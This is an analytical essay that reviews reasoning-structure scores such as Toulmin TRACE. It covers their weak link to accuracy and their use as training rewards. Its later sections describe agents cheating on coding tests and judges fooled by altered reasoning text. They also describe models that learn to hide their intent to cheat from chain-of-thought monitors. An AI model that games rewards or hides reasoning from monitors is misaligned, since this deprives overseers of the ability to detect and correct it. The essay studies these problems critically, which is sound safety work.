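State validity is the average of a score given to each sentence for how closely its labels match one of ten approved combinations, such as a claim alone or evidence with a warrant. The score is the number of labels the sentence shares with the closest combination, divided by the number of distinct labels across both. A sentence labeled as a claim with a qualifier therefore scores 1/2, and one labeled only as a rebuttal or only as monitoring scores 0.

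Transition coherence looks at how the labels of neighbouring sentences follow each other. Moving from evidence to a claim is good, and moving from one qualifier to another is bad:

transition coherence = ½ × ((good − bad) / all transitions + 1)

In one of the paper's cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a wrong answer about how oxygen behaves in acidic and basic solutions because it assumed that oxygen reacts faster in acid. Its reasoning still received an excellent score of 0.86. Of its 15 sentences, 13 scored 1, one scored 0.5 and one scored 0, so state validity was 13.5 / 15 = 0.90. In the published labels, 14 of the 27 transitions were good and none were bad, so coherence was ½ × (14/27 + 1) = 0.76. The total was therefore 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.86.

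Kim and Yang acknowledge that the score measures structure and ignores facts, but well-structured reasoning can also score low. In another case, GPT-OSS-20B correctly diagnosed a patient with schizophreniform disorder and scored only 0.42. Kim and Yang attribute the low score to hesitation and treat the answer as recall. Yet the model gave what a doctor would call a differential diagnosis, ruling out one alternative because the patient had no acute stressor and another because the symptoms had lasted only six weeks. Both sentences scored 0 for state validity because neither a rebuttal alone nor a rebuttal with a qualifier overlaps with an approved combination.

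Three researchers labelled 400 sentences to check the classifier. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.672, and the classifier's average F1 against their labels was 0.666. It did best on qualifiers (0.821), which have obvious verbal cues, and worst on warrants (0.547), which carry the inference from evidence to claim. Nobody rated the quality of whole chains of thought, so the human evidence supports the classifier's sentence labels but not the reasoning score.

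### The correlation with accuracy

Kim and Yang collected 26,320 chains of thought from seven models on 39 benchmarks. The score had a correlation of 0.741 with accuracy, while text length, vocabulary diversity and a measure of fluency had correlations between −0.21 and 0.23.

This correlation uses 273 points, one for each model on each benchmark. Each point averages up to 100 answers, so the correlation gives little information about single answers. Correct answers scored higher than incorrect ones on average, but only by 0.038 to 0.071, depending on the subject.

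Much of the correlation between score and accuracy may reflect benchmark difficulty. Models probably hedge more on harder questions, which lowers the score, and they also get more of those questions wrong. The correlations within each model (0.78 to 0.91) don't rule this out, because they still compare easy benchmarks with hard ones. When the seven models are compared on the same questions, the published averages correlate at about 0.92 on GPQA, 0.53 on MMLU-Pro and 0.32 on AIME. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1 was right 92% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 32%, but their reasoning scores were 0.581 and 0.582.

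The correlation is also partly a product of fitting, because Kim and Yang compared different arrangements of good and bad transitions and kept the one that correlated best with accuracy on these benchmarks. They don't report a correlation on benchmarks left out of that comparison.

A separate test used the score to predict which of two models' responses GPT-4.1 would prefer. The predictions were right 64.4% of the time in mathematics, 55.8% in coding and 50.0% in creative writing, which is no better than guessing. Vocabulary diversity alone was right 58.6% of the time in mathematics. The mathematics percentages would be consistent with a set of 87 comparisons. If so, the score predicted five more of them correctly than vocabulary diversity did.

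### Why Toulmin TRACE helped as a reward

On this evidence, Toulmin TRACE looks like an unpromising reward. But when Kim and Yang trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on grade-school problems from GSM8K, adding the score to the reward improved accuracy on both sets of test questions:

| Reward | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.75% | 55.80% |
| Accuracy and length | 77.86% | 57.93% |
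| Accuracy, length and Toulmin TRACE | 84.69% | 59.90% |

The full reward was

reward = 2 × accuracy + Toulmin TRACE + length bonus

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other two terms can't exceed 1 each, and the length bonus is always below 1. A wrong answer therefore earns less than 2 and a correct answer earns at least 2, so the structure score can never make a wrong answer worth more than a correct one.

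The structure score can still provide a training signal when accuracy doesn't. The training method compares four attempts at each problem and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. When all four are correct or all four are wrong, the accuracy term is the same for each and gives the model nothing to learn from, but the structure score still distinguishes between them.

Kim and Yang infer that the score guides the model towards sounder reasoning. That is possible, but they don't report that anyone read the trained model's solutions. Since the score penalizes doubt and repeated checking, training may also have stopped the model from second-guessing correct work. That would help on easy arithmetic but could hurt on problems where the first attempt is often wrong.

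Their preliminary runs without the accuracy term failed in much the same way as those of Tiwari and colleagues. When rewarded for structure alone, the model cut its reasoning to a single claim with minimal evidence. The formula encourages this by giving a perfect score of 1.0 to one sentence of evidence followed by one claim. When a length bonus was added, the model wrote longer arguments that were well structured but factually irrelevant.

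The two papers' main training runs differ in several ways at once:

| | Tiwari and colleagues | Kim and Yang |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | None | Twice the weight of the structure score |
| Problems | AIME 2024, competition mathematics | GSM8K, grade-school arithmetic |
| Accuracy before training | Near zero | 74.75% |
| Length of training | Reward at its maximum within 100 steps in the Qwen run | One pass through the training problems |

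Kim and Yang's failed runs suggest that the accuracy term is the most important difference, because Kim and Yang changed the reward in those runs and kept the rest of the project much the same. The other differences probably matter too. Tiwari and colleagues' model must have seen the same 30 problems repeatedly, while Kim and Yang's model saw each problem once. In a longer run, their model might learn to raise the structure score among correct answers without reasoning better. Training it for several more passes and having people compare correct solutions from before and after would test this.

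Liu and colleagues describe two other methods that tie process rewards to correct answers. One counts the process reward only when the code passes its tests, and the other uses it only to compare correct answers. Both keep a fluent wrong answer from earning more than a correct one, but a model can still make the reasoning in its correct answers look better than it is. A developer who has trained on a score therefore needs other evidence that reasoning improved. Another score of the same kind may not be enough, since the faithfulness scores in Sun and colleagues' experiments rose together.

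### Agents can also game outcome rewards

An accuracy term protects the reward only if the model can't cheat on the answer. Arithmetic with a hidden answer key is fairly safe. But tests for coding agents may accept faulty patches, as SWE-bench's do, and Liu and colleagues cite models that learned to cheat on test cases they knew.

Cheating can greatly distort a measurement of what an agent can do. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these estimates robust. If a developer rewarded every run that passed, including those that cheated, training would reinforce the cheating along with the skill.

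Reading the whole trajectory might catch some of this, but a judge can be persuaded. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing a web agent's reasoning text while leaving its actions the same could lead judges to count failed runs as successes. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training on human preferences also made models more persuasive to human evaluators, who then accepted wrong answers more often. High agreement with human raters before training therefore does not guarantee that either the judge or the raters will be reliable afterwards.

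### Hiding the chain of thought from graders

One response is to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published reinforcement learning guidelines under which automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company wants to be able to monitor that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. If graders penalize a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down its intention. Liu and colleagues describe this result in work that made a monitor's verdict part of the training objective, where the model could learn to hide its cheating instead of stopping.

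Not rewarding hidden reasoning conflicts with the main argument for process rewards, which is that rewarding steps people approve of should make models reason in ways people can follow. The Filtered Reasoning Score, Toulmin TRACE and process reward models all score the reasoning text, so a developer who follows OpenAI's guidelines could use them to evaluate a model but not to reward its hidden reasoning. The text would then be better evidence, because training would not have directly pushed the model to make it look good.

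OpenAI accidentally broke its own rule against grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with this analysis and notes that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

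These accidents are weak evidence that grading the reasoning is safe. The graders had access to the text, but OpenAI wasn't trying to make the models' reasoning score well. A reasoning score used as a reward would push the reasoning to score well at every step of training. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. Checking during training could catch a gradual decline that a test at the end would find too late to prevent.

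Developers could still reward an agent's process by scoring only its actions, as AgentLens does. But an agent trained on that score could learn to act for show too, running tests at the expected stage and ignoring the results.
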